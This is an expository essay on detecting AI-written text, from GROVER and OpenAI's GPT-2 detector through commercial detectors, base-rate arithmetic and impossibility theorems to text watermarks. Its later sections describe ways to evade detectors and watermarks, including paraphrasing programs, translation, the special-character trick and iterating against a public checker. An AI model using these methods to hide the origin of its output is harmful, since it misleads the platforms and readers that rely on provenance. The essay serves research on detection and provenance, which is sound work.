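In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built a text generator, GROVER, to study how to detect the articles it writes. GROVER can write a complete news article, including the headline, date and authors, and the user can specify any of these, such as a headline linking vaccines to autism. Readers rated its rewrites of articles from propaganda sites as more trustworthy than the originals (2.42 versus 2.19 on a scale up to 3).

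To turn GROVER into a detector, the team added a special marker to the end of each article. The model's internal state at that marker is a list of numbers that depends on the whole article. A small extra layer uses those numbers to label the article "human" or "machine". The team trained this version on 5,000 articles by GROVER and 5,000 real ones. The largest detector was right 92% of the time about articles from the largest generator.

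The paper compares this accuracy with 73% for the best existing detectors, but much of the gap comes from model size. GROVER's largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, while the largest rivals had about 350 million. Among detectors of that smaller size, GROVER scored 80%, GPT-2 70% and BERT 68%, so GROVER's advantage in recognising its own text was about 10 points. An attacker with a bigger model also had an advantage, since the smallest GROVER detector scored only 71% against the largest generator.

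Zellers and colleagues explain the advantage through nucleus sampling. Suppose each word a person writes has a probability p of falling within the set the sampler allows. The chance that all n words of a human text fall within it is pⁿ. With p = 0.96 and n = 200, that is about 0.0003, or one text in 3,500. Text generated with nucleus sampling always stays within the set. A detector can use this difference if it can locate the cut-off, and the model that generated the text can locate it most accurately.

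Removing the restriction doesn't make the text undetectable. The generator was trained only on human text, so once it writes something odd, it must continue from text unlike its training data, and it drifts further from human writing as it goes on. Detection was hardest for p between about 0.94 and 0.98, where the sampler removes the worst choices without removing too many others.

It was less clear how well GROVER would detect text from other people's generators. When it trained on only 16 to 256 articles from the largest generator, with the rest of its machine-written examples from a weaker one, its accuracy was about 78%. Rowan Zellers, the paper's first author, reported in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that it recognised GPT-2's news articles 96% of the time with no training on GPT-2. Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to write fake reviews, and GROVER identified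 the Amazon ones with 97% accuracy. But GROVER's public demonstration missed most of the text that the Middlebury researchers gave it from their extremist versions of GPT-2. Accuracy evidently depends a great deal on the attacker's subject and model, and a platform would not know either in advance.

OpenAI released its last detector in November with the full GPT-2 model. *GPT-2 1.5B release* describes how the company trained RoBERTa, an improved relative of BERT, to distinguish the full model's output from web pages. RoBERTa had learned language by filling in blanks using the words on both sides, which makes it poorly suited to writing. The detector was right about 95% of the time.

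OpenAI's tests also gave other developers some practical advice:

- Training on nucleus samples gave good results on the other kinds of text, much as Ippolito and colleagues found with BERT.
- Training on passages of random length helped with short texts. Accuracy passed 90% at roughly 70 English words.
- A detector trained on a large GPT-2's text also worked on smaller versions, but one trained on a small version's text did poorly on larger ones.

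The last finding is a problem for anyone preparing during a warning period, because the public gets the small model first. OpenAI had avoided this problem for GPT-2 by publishing samples from the large model in May, but it still expected detection to get harder as models grew.

### Why 95% is not enough

All these accuracy figures come from tests in which about half of the texts were artificial. On a real platform in 2019, the share would have been tiny. If a generator wrote 1% of a million posts, a detector that classified both human and artificial posts correctly 95% of the time would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 artificial ones. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the 990,000 human posts, or 49,500. About 16% of its 59,000 flags would be correct.

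In general,

share of flags that are correct = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of posts that are artificial, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate. When π is small, f matters much more than t.

| Accuracy on both kinds | Artificial posts caught, of 10,000 | Human posts wrongly flagged, of 990,000 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
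| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that a deployed detector would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99% on many kinds of generated text. The table shows why, and even this estimate may be too low. If only one post in a thousand were machine-generated, a detector with 99.9% accuracy would be wrong about half the posts it flagged. Going from 95% to 99.9% means removing 49 of every 50 errors, and nobody was close to doing that in 2019.

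OpenAI therefore recommended combining its RoBERTa detector with human judgement, public education and metadata. Metadata here means information about a post other than its words, such as how long the user took to type it or how many accounts share the same internet address.

### Suspecting an account instead of a post

Middlebury's researchers found a use for a detector that missed nearly all machine-written text. GROVER flagged only a small percentage of their generated extremist samples, but it correctly identified almost all the human text they gave it. They argued that if it flagged even 1% or 2% of the posts from one account or network, an expert would have reason to suspect that a language model was being used.

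A detector that is useless for judging a single post can still work very well for judging an account with many posts. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 2% of artificial posts and wrongly flags one human post in 10,000. An account with 500 artificial posts will collect about 10 flags, while one with 500 human posts will collect 0.05 on average. If investigators look at every account with three or more flags, they will find over 99% of the artificial accounts of this size and wrongly suspect about one human account in 50,000.

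The calculation assumes that the false-positive rate is that low and that errors are independent. Middlebury's test gave a result near 100%, but its sample was too small to show whether the detector wrongly flags one human post in 10,000 or one in 200. At one in 200, a human account with 500 posts would collect 2.5 flags on average, and many innocent people would pass the limit of three. The errors may also not be independent, because a person who writes in a repetitive or formulaic way may set off the detector repeatedly.

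The method also needs a lot of text from one source, so a teacher can't use it on a single essay. If an attacker spread the posts over hundreds of new accounts, the platform would first have to use metadata to link them.

### Did defenders need the generator?

Zellers and colleagues concluded from GROVER's results that publishing strong generators was critical for defence, because the generator was the best detector of its own text. In an article for The Gradient, Zellers added that GROVER's largest version had cost only about $35,000 to train, so a serious propagandist could afford to train a larger model and would not wait for one to be released. He also thought existing models were too hard to control to do much damage, since propaganda has to convey a specific message. He expected that giving researchers a restricted demonstration would either fail to stop misuse or hinder research.

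OpenAI agreed that release had benefits but said it also enabled misuse and that the defences had weaknesses. It also had evidence against the central claim. RoBERTa, which is not a generator, consistently detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 of similar size did. OpenAI thought this was because a model that doesn't have to generate text can process it in both directions. Later researchers often also used RoBERTa. *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) describes a large body of detection work based on it and notes the contradiction with GROVER's result.

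The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Zellers and colleagues compared GROVER with BERT on news articles, while OpenAI compared GPT-2 with RoBERTa on web pages. Neither team ran the other's comparison. GROVER had an advantage on news because it had trained on 120 gigabytes of it, although Zellers and colleagues tried to reduce this advantage by giving BERT extra training on news. OpenAI's result still shows that a generator need not be the best detector of its own output.

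That matters for release policy because training a detector like RoBERTa requires only samples of the generator's text, which a developer can publish without releasing the model. Researchers need the model only to test detectors against fine-tuned versions of it, so OpenAI's finding weakens the case for releasing models to everybody more than the case for giving them to researchers.

At first the GROVER team gave the largest version to more than 30 research teams that applied. Zellers found the vetting slow and disliked that his group had made up the rules alone. The team dropped the application form on 17 September 2019 because, according to *Code for Defending Against Neural Fake News*, several other large models were already public and the team saw little use for GROVER outside research.

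Publishing a detector can help attackers evade it. An attacker can write many versions of a post, run the detector on each and use one that passes. If the detector misses 5% of artificial texts, this takes about 20 attempts on average, which a program can easily make. OpenAI acknowledged that its RoBERTa detector would help people evade detection but released it to support research. The GROVER team warned on its project page, *Grover* (2019), that a strong detector of this type is also a strong generator of disinformation, and that detection accuracy might fall in practice.

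### Whether anyone used them

The detectors were ready in time, and the warning prompted at least some of the work. GROVER's training data run to March 2019, so its training must have begun after OpenAI's February announcement. In a footnote, the GROVER paper credits OpenAI's staged release, among other work, with drawing attention to machine-written disinformation. GLTR's public version uses the model OpenAI released in February.

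Zellers and colleagues urged platforms to scan news articles as YouTube scans uploaded videos, and to have people check the results because the scans could flag real news. No platform appears to have done this with the 2019 detectors. GLTR's demonstration had 30,000 page views in its first month, and news websites and policy researchers contacted the team to discuss the ethics of generated text. This is evidence of public interest in the demonstration, but not that newsrooms or moderation teams relied on it.

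Platforms also had other ways of detecting abuse that they already trusted. OpenAI reviewed what Twitter, Facebook, Google and Microsoft had published about fighting abuse and found that all four stressed signals other than a post's content, such as internet addresses, timing and links between accounts. A company that relied on those signals had little reason to add a text detector with a 5% error rate.

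The RoBERTa detector stayed available, and Microsoft's catalogue of AI models lists it as *roberta-base-openai-detector*, a tool for recognising GPT-2's output. The clearest sign of everyday use came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when volunteer moderators on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and its sister sites began using detectors to justify suspending users. One detector that Stack Overflow assessed was Hugging Face's, which was probably OpenAI's 2019 model, since Hugging Face hosts it. Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, told moderators to stop using detectors this way because of false positives. IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) reported that by June 2023 many moderators were on strike over the company's policy on AI-written posts.

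## How text detection fared after ChatGPT

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019 and ChatGPT in November 2022. The first detectors tried on ChatGPT's text did badly, and OpenAI withdrew its own detector after six months. By 2025, however, at least one commercial detector could recognise unedited AI text with very few errors, and by late 2026 general-purpose language models could too. Text that both a person and a model worked on is still hard to detect.

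### Between GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Detection research continued during those three years, mostly on generators the researchers already knew. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies from 2019 and 2020 that used trained neural networks for detection. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), in 2020 Uchendu and colleagues introduced the task of identifying which of several generators had written a text, and in 2021 they found that a classifier trained on a fixed set of generators could tell them apart.

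The weakness of a detector trained on a fixed set of text is that it must be retrained for every new language model, as Sadasivan and colleagues note. A likelihood threshold like the one OpenAI used in 2019 needs no retraining, but it works best when the tester can run the model that wrote the text, and nobody outside OpenAI could run the model behind ChatGPT.

DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, had the same limitation. It makes many slightly reworded copies of a passage and compares the probabilities a language model assigns to the original and to the copies. If a model wrote the passage, rewording usually makes it less probable, because the model had already picked likely words.

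### OpenAI's second detector

OpenAI released a new detector on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) explains that the company fine-tuned a language model on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a person and one by a model. The AI-written texts came from models built by OpenAI and other developers. On a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier correctly flagged 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI had set the threshold high to limit false positives, which helps explain why the classifier missed so many AI-written texts.

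Take again a school with 1,000 essays, of which a language model wrote 100. At these rates the classifier would catch 26 of them and wrongly flag 81 of the students' own, so three flags in four would be wrong. (A challenge set presumably contains harder texts than usual, so everyday results may have been better.)

OpenAI openly warned that its classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and could be extremely confident and wrong about text unlike its training data. It advised people to use the classifier only for English. Some texts can't be classified at all, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it. OpenAI still called the classifier significantly more reliable on recent models' text than its "previously released classifier", presumably the GPT-2 detector, which must have performed very poorly by then.

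On 20 July 2023 OpenAI took the classifier offline because of its low accuracy and said it was researching better ways to establish where text comes from. It had developed a watermark for text but did not release it. Universities had meanwhile adopted other companies' detectors. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) reported that Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-checking software, had run its AI detector on 65 million essays in three months.

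False positives were a particular risk for people writing in a second language. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven popular detectors on 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and only two essays passed every detector. When the researchers had ChatGPT revise the essays, the average rate fell to 11.6%.

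Liang and colleagues traced much of this to perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text's words. (It equals e^−L, where L is the average log-probability of the words, as in the 2019 likelihood detector.) People writing in a second language may keep to common words and constructions, which gives their text a low perplexity, much like a model's. But Schnell also describes detectors that Jiang and colleagues built specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a US admissions test. Those detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers.

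### Does better AI make detection impossible?

In March 2023, while OpenAI's classifier was still online, Sadasivan and colleagues published a theorem about the best possible detector, which suggested that the difficulty of detecting AI-generated text might be permanent.

Imagine a list of every possible text x. Let h(x) be the probability that a person writes it and m(x) the probability that a model does. The total variation distance between the two sources is

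TV = ½ × Σ |m(x) − h(x)|

It is 0 if people and the model write exactly the same texts equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. The theorem links TV to AUROC, another name for the AUC that GLTR's makers reported: the chance of ranking an AI text above a human one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. For every detector,

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875.

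A simple case gives exactly this result. Suppose half of what people write is text the model would never produce, and half of what the model writes is text no person would. The other half of each comes from a shared pool of phrases that both use in the same way, so TV is 0.5. If one human text and one AI text are chosen at random, there is a 75% chance that at least one comes from outside the pool, and an ideal detector then ranks the pair correctly. In the other 25% of cases, both come from the pool and the detector can only guess, so it is right half the time. Its overall score is 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875.

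The bound comes from a limit that matters more in practice. At any threshold, the share of AI texts that a detector catches can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text. With a TV of 0.5, a platform that accepts false alarms on 1% of human posts can catch at most 51% of AI posts, whatever detector it uses.

Nobody disputes the mathematics, and Sadasivan and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising. But the argument that detection must fail also depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text shrinking as models improve. That is much harder to establish, because measuring TV exactly would require the probability of every possible text. The paper's simulations and estimates suggest that more advanced models can come closer to human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues also point out that someone could train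 a model to imitate one particular group of people.

Another group at the University of Maryland replied within about a month. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound for a single text but observe that a detector often has more to go on, such as all the posts from one account. If a detector sees n independent texts from the same source, the distance between the two possibilities grows roughly as

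TVₙ ≈ 1 − e^(−nC)

where C is a positive number whenever human and AI writing differ at all. With a TV of 0.1, the best AUROC on one text is about 0.6, which is nearly useless. As n increases it approaches 1.

Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of AI posts and 45% of human ones, so that the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1. Anyone judging from one post is wrong 45% of the time. With 100 posts from the same account, counting those that contain the phrase and choosing the likelier source gives an error rate of about 16%. With 500 posts, the rate falls to about 1%. The number of texts needed rises with 1/TV², so halving the distance means about four times as many texts are needed.

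Like Middlebury's method of judging whole accounts, this doesn't help with a single essay. A longer essay contains more evidence, but Schnell cautions that the bound alone doesn't guarantee that the error approaches zero as a text grows. Whether it does depends on how human and AI writing differ over greater lengths.

Schnell also objects, more fundamentally, that both papers treat human writing and AI writing as single sources. Schoolchildren, novelists and scientists working in a second language all write differently, and so do different models given different instructions. A detector for general use has to separate every kind of human writing from every kind of AI writing, and a large distance between one pair of sources is no evidence about untested pairs. Liang's essays seem to have belonged to an untested pair.

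### Commercial detectors pull ahead

By 2025 the best products worked far better than experience in 2023 had suggested they would. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, too early for a chatbot to have written them. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote a counterpart to every passage, with similar content and length.

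The ranges below run from the best to the worst result across kinds of text and, for missed passages, across models.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed | AI passages missed with false positives capped at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0.05–0.3% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 0.2–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 0.4–14% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | over 99% |

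The first two columns of figures overstate the performance of all four detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each one using these same texts. The last column is closer to what an institution might do, which is to decide what share of human texts it will tolerate flagging, which Jabarian and Imas call a policy cap, and then set the threshold to stay within it. Under a stricter cap of 0.5%, Pangram still missed less than 0.4% of AI text. GPTZero detected no AI text under that cap, evidently because a few human passages had received its highest scores, so no threshold could exclude them.

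The RoBERTa program is the smaller version of OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector. An appendix dates it to 2020, but its description, an OpenAI detector fine-tuned on GPT-2's public output, otherwise matches the one released in November 2019. With the threshold at 0.5, it labelled 95% of the human passages as AI. That is surprising for a detector that OpenAI had found about 95% accurate on GPT-2, and a replication by another team would be useful. Its AUROC was also poor, though, between 0.40 and 0.78. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) got an AUROC of 0.44, worse than guessing, from OpenAI's GPT-2-era detector on government texts that models had rewritten in a deliberately artificial style.

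Companies that sell detectors have disclosed only part of what they do differently. GPTZero uses perplexity and how much it varies across a text. Pangram, which says it does not use perplexity, trains a neural network, repeatedly searches for human texts that the network misclassifies, and trains it on those too. This directly targets false positives, and no published description of the 2019 detectors mentions anything like it.

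In July 2026 Epoch AI tested newer versions of the three commercial products on 495 human passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 of those were fiction. The detectors missed at most 1% of the texts that models wrote from a plain request, such as one for a short story about a lost dog.

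When Epoch AI asked the models to imitate a particular author, Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to detect, and each detector missed about a quarter or more of them. The theorem would lead one to expect these misses, since imitating an author brings the model's text closer to that person's.

Zero errors in 495 passages is a good result, but the true error rate could be as high as about 0.6%. On a platform where AI writes 1% of posts, a rate that high would make more than a third of flags wrong. Determining whether a detector was good enough for a platform would require a much larger set of human texts.

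### General-purpose models as detectors

Desai and colleagues supplied such a set in November 2026. They gave ordinary language models each document and asked who had written its prose and who had come up with its ideas. The models had no web access and no examples to compare. The more than 36,000 documents came from 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction, reviews and academic writing. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Carbon flagged one (0.01%) of the 9,687 English texts that the researchers were confident people had written, and Pangram flagged none.

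One co-author works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, so the makers of both tools helped make the comparison. Pangram's interest probably didn't shape the main finding, since it was that customers can get the same accuracy elsewhere for less money. At standard prices, checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. Many of the collections were public before the models finished training, which might have helped the models, but accuracy on 200 newer stories was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

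If AI writes 1% of a million posts on the platform from the 2019 example, a detector with these figures catches 9,700 of the 10,000 AI posts and wrongly flags 99 of the 990,000 human ones. About 99% of its flags are correct, compared with 16% for a detector that is 95% accurate on both AI and human posts. If AI writes one post in a thousand, about 91% of the flags are still correct.

The result depends heavily on that single error in 9,687 texts. One error is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06%. Desai and colleagues also found that Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram considered human. Some of those articles may really have been AI-written, but if none were, the platform would do much worse:

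| False-positive rate | Human posts wrongly flagged, of 990,000 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, as measured | 99 | 99% |
| 0.06%, if the one error was lucky | 594 | 94% |
| 0.5%, as on recent news | 4,950 | 66% |

Social media posts are also much shorter than these documents, which averaged 751 words. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human passages under 50 words, depending on the kind of text. Desai and colleagues left other languages out of their false-positive figures because they suspected machine translation had affected some of those texts.

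Detecting AI text that nobody has tried to disguise has become easier as models have grown, contrary to what OpenAI expected in 2019. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o from 2024 averaged 55% in judging who wrote the prose, GPT-5.2 from 2025 averaged 75%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94%. Detection ability correlated closely with general ability across the 61 models for which Desai and colleagues had both measurements.

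The limit behind the impossibility theorem also implies that a detector can catch 97% of AI texts while flagging 0.01% of human ones only if the total variation distance (TV) between the two is at least about 0.97 for the texts in the test. So AI and human text were still almost completely separate in late 2026, seven years and many generations of models after GPT-2. Part of the reason may be that each large developer's models have distinctive habits. In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models. The detectors identified habits such as GPT models' hedging and Gemini's heavy use of adjectives. Developers could presumably train some of these habits away, so the separation may not last.

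The same skill can expose people who write anonymously. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 confidential peer reviews from a 2020 conference.

### Edited and rewritten text

Detectors do much worse when a person and a model share the work. In the 860-document sample, the leading general-purpose models correctly classified about 77–81% of the prose that a model had written, rewritten or polished from a person's ideas. Part of the problem is that mixed text is hard to label. One collection includes texts in which edits changed about 2% of the words, and Desai and colleagues counted these as AI prose. Pangram's definition of AI prose requires more editing than that, so the researchers did not score Pangram on these texts.

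Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, studied what this could mean for students, using 642 published academic abstracts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 abstracts from 2013–2015, which fits the other evidence on purely human text. After a model improved the prose of each abstract, Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%.

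Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the rules for using AI. A model had reworded the text, and the prompt allowed it to do more than correct grammar. But a university that permits help with language and forbids ghostwriting would need to tell the two apart, and a detector's score can't do that. Pangram also flagged 15% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023–2025, and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram's rate was 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Nobody knows how many of those scholars had used AI, so these figures can't be treated as false-positive rates either.

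Companies also sell programs that rewrite AI text to evade detectors. Jabarian and Imas found in 2025 that Pangram missed at most 5% of the output of one such program, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most cases. Karr and colleagues tried a different program on newer versions of both detectors, and over 96% of the rewritten text got through. Pangram's 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against future programs. Students who openly use AI to polish their English are also more likely to be flagged than students who pay to hide their use of AI.

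But rewriting text to evade detection can introduce factual errors. Wang and colleagues tested 11 commercial rewriting programs, and each changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35–65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the changes were to sample phrases in quotation marks and did little harm, but 10 of the 11 programs also altered numbers or names in at least a fifth of the documents. Such errors could get a student or journalist into trouble, though a propagandist might not care about them.

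### Who uses detectors now

The newsletter platform Substack has offered readers an AI detector since 21 July 2026. *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature* (McPhee, 2026) reports that readers can have Pangram check any post published from that afternoon on and see what percentage of it is AI content. The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’* adds that the detector also works on notes, replies and comments longer than 100 words, and that only the person who runs the scan sees the result.

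Some writers objected, as the title of 404 Media's *Substackers say new AI detection tool is a witch hunt* indicates. Substack told 404 Media that the tool does not penalise AI-assisted writing or affect which posts people discover. Writers can switch off scans of their posts and report results they think are wrong. These precautions are sensible given the evidence on edited text, but they also let writers who want to hide their use of AI opt out.

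Percentages are also easy to misread. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" might mean the probability that an AI wrote the text, the share of sentences that look artificial, or a score on the company's own scale. Substack's figure is an estimate of how much of the text is AI-generated, but the display does little to keep readers from mistaking it for the probability that an AI wrote it.

Other organisations use Pangram in their own work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop free future* lists NewsGuard, which rates news outlets; PubShield, which scans manuscripts; and Tremau, a content-moderation company. Schools and universities were among the earliest and heaviest users of detectors, though some have since changed how they assess students instead of using them.

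OpenAI first warned about machine-written text in February 2019. The earliest test that found a dependable detector, by Jabarian and Imas, appeared in August 2025, six and a half years later and nearly three years after ChatGPT. Pangram's developers had described their classifier in a 2024 publication, so it may have been good enough somewhat sooner. In four tests up to November 2026, successive versions of Pangram flagged none of about 12,500 human texts, using the 0.5 threshold for Jabarian and Imas's test. OpenAI's 2019 standard was an accuracy of at least 99.9%. The best tools now meet it on human writing but still miss about 3% of unedited AI text.

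## Watermarks and signed records of origin

Programs such as Pangram look for traces that a model leaves by accident. A developer can also leave a trace on purpose, by hiding a pattern in the output (a watermark) or attaching a signed statement of origin to the file. Both methods depend on the developer's cooperation, which came slowly for text. OpenAI had a working text watermark by the time it released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it did not announce one for ChatGPT's users until October 2026, after a European law had made marking compulsory. Signed records for photographs and video originated in a project that began in 2019, and they started appearing in cameras and image generators in 2023.

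### How a text watermark works

The easiest method to follow is the "green list", which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) set out in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. This watermark changes how the program running the model draws each token from the vocabulary. Before each new token, the program

1. combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number;
2. uses that number to shuffle the vocabulary and put a fixed share of it, γ, on a green list and the rest on a red list;
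3. raises the scores of the green tokens;
4. draws the next token using the adjusted scores.

The lists change with the previous token, so the text doesn't favour any one word throughout and a reader sees nothing odd. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists from the text without running the model.

The strength of the mark depends on δ, the amount the program adds to each green token's score. Adding 2 multiplies a token's weight by e², or about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's chance rises from 50% to 88%. The mark has almost no effect when the model is nearly certain of the next word. After "Barack", the word "Obama" might have a probability of 99.9%. If it lands on the red list and every alternative is green, its probability drops only to about 99.3%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a simpler version that banned red tokens altogether,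 which would have stopped the model from finishing that name about half the time.

The checker counts green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will hit the green one by luck a share γ of the time, so in a text of T tokens the expected count is γT. If the actual count is g, then

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

gives the distance between the two in standard deviations. Take a text of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary green and 140 green tokens in the text. Luck would produce about 100, and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1. So z is 40/7.1, or about 5.7. An unmarked text would score that high about once in 130 million times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging anything with z above 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

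The false-positive rate of a watermark detector can be calculated mathematically. An ordinary detector has to be tested on samples of human writing, so its measured rate can be badly wrong for people the samples left out, as it was for the non-native speakers in Liang's experiment. Because the green lists are random, a writer with a plain vocabulary is no more likely to use green tokens than a novelist. Repetition can still cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name forty times contains forty green tokens. Counting each distinct pair of tokens only once fixes this.

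In the paper's main test, a small language model continued passages of news-like web text for 200 tokens each. The marked texts had about 160 green tokens on average, and the checker caught 98.4% of them at the threshold of 4. Suppose again that AI writes 1% of a million posts. At this threshold, the checker would catch 9,840 of the 10,000 AI posts and wrongly flag about 30 of the 990,000 human ones. But every AI post would have to come from a marked model, run to about 150 words and reach the platform unedited, and a propagandist can avoid all three conditions.

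### Short texts, rewriting and open models

A short text has few tokens for the checker to count. If the share of green tokens stays the same, z grows with the square root of the text's length. These figures are for a text that is 70% green.

| Tokens | Green tokens | z | Chance of this score in unmarked text (normal approximation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 2.2 | 1 in 70 |
| 50 | 35 | 2.8 | 1 in 430 |
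| 100 | 70 | 4.0 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 200 | 140 | 5.7 | 1 in 130 million |

Many social media posts belong in the top two rows, and a platform that acted on a score of 2.2 would accuse thousands of people.

Predictable text is also hard to watermark, whatever its length. In most of the texts that Kirchenbauer and colleagues' checker missed, the model was reciting, or nearly reciting, something it had memorised. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica* as an example. After the first word, only one continuation is right, so there is no choice of words that could carry a mark. Computer code is often predictable too.

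Editing removes the mark gradually. If all 1,000 tokens in a text are green, an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way still leaves 600 green, for a z of 6.3. The mark is much easier to remove from a shorter text in which it is weaker to begin with. If someone replaces a random quarter of the tokens in the 200-token example, the mark survives in only about 56% of the text, because each token's list depends on the token before it and both must be unchanged. The expected green count falls from 140 to about 122 and z falls to 3.2, below the threshold.

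Having another model reword the whole text, or translating it, replaces nearly all the marked choices at once. OpenAI has also described a simpler trick, in which the user asks the model to put a special character between every two words and then deletes the characters. This works against the green-list method because the program chose each list using the inserted character, and without that character the checker rebuilds different lists.

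Openly released models are harder to watermark because the watermark comes from the program that selects the words, not from the model's parameters. Anyone running the model on their own computer can use a program that doesn't add it. Even when companies host an open model and willingly mark its output, checking for the watermark is awkward. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies offering the same model, each with its own key. To check one post, a reader would have to consult a hundred separate checkers.

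The companies could publish their keys, but then anyone could forge a watermark by choosing green words for a text that no model wrote. Keeping the key secret and offering a public checker prevents most forgery, but an attacker could then edit a text until the checker no longer flags it. This problem, which OpenAI and the GROVER team also faced when they published their detectors in 2019, helps explain why companies have been slow to let the public check text. Brookings concludes that a realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that watermarks identify most of the output of popular models. It expects them to be of limited use where the stakes are high.

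### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a different kind of text watermark in 2022. It changes only the source of the randomness. For each candidate word, the key and the preceding words produce a number r between 0 and 1 that looks random. The program then picks the word with the highest value of

r^(1/p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word. Say the choice is between "overcast", with p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, and "grey", with p = 0.4 and r = 0.7. The values are 0.31 and 0.41, so the program writes "grey". Across many contexts "overcast" would still win 60% of the time, exactly as it would without a watermark. But the winning words tend to have high values of r, and a checker with the key can test whether the average is higher than the 0.5 it would find in any other text.

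In a lecture he published on his blog two days before ChatGPT's release, Aaronson said that OpenAI had a working watermarking prototype and that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. This defence therefore did well on timing, because it existed before ChatGPT made machine-written text common, and OpenAI could have switched it on from the first day.

In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that a tool for watermarking ChatGPT's text had been available inside OpenAI for almost two years and that staff had argued intensely over releasing it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content* reports that internal documents put the tool's effectiveness at 99.9%. That figure is hard to use without knowing how long the texts were, whether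 anyone had edited them, and how often the tool flagged human writing.

The Journal also reported two surveys from April 2023, which Willison (2024) considered the key part of the story. In the first, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users expected detection technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival product did not.

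OpenAI replied the same day in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), which confirmed that the watermark existed and called it highly accurate even after local changes such as paraphrasing. The update gave several reasons for not releasing it. Translation, rewording by another model and the special-character trick all defeated the watermark. Watermarking might also stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Across a very large volume of text, even a low false-positive rate would produce many false accusations. OpenAI had also put images, audio and video first because most people considered them riskier.

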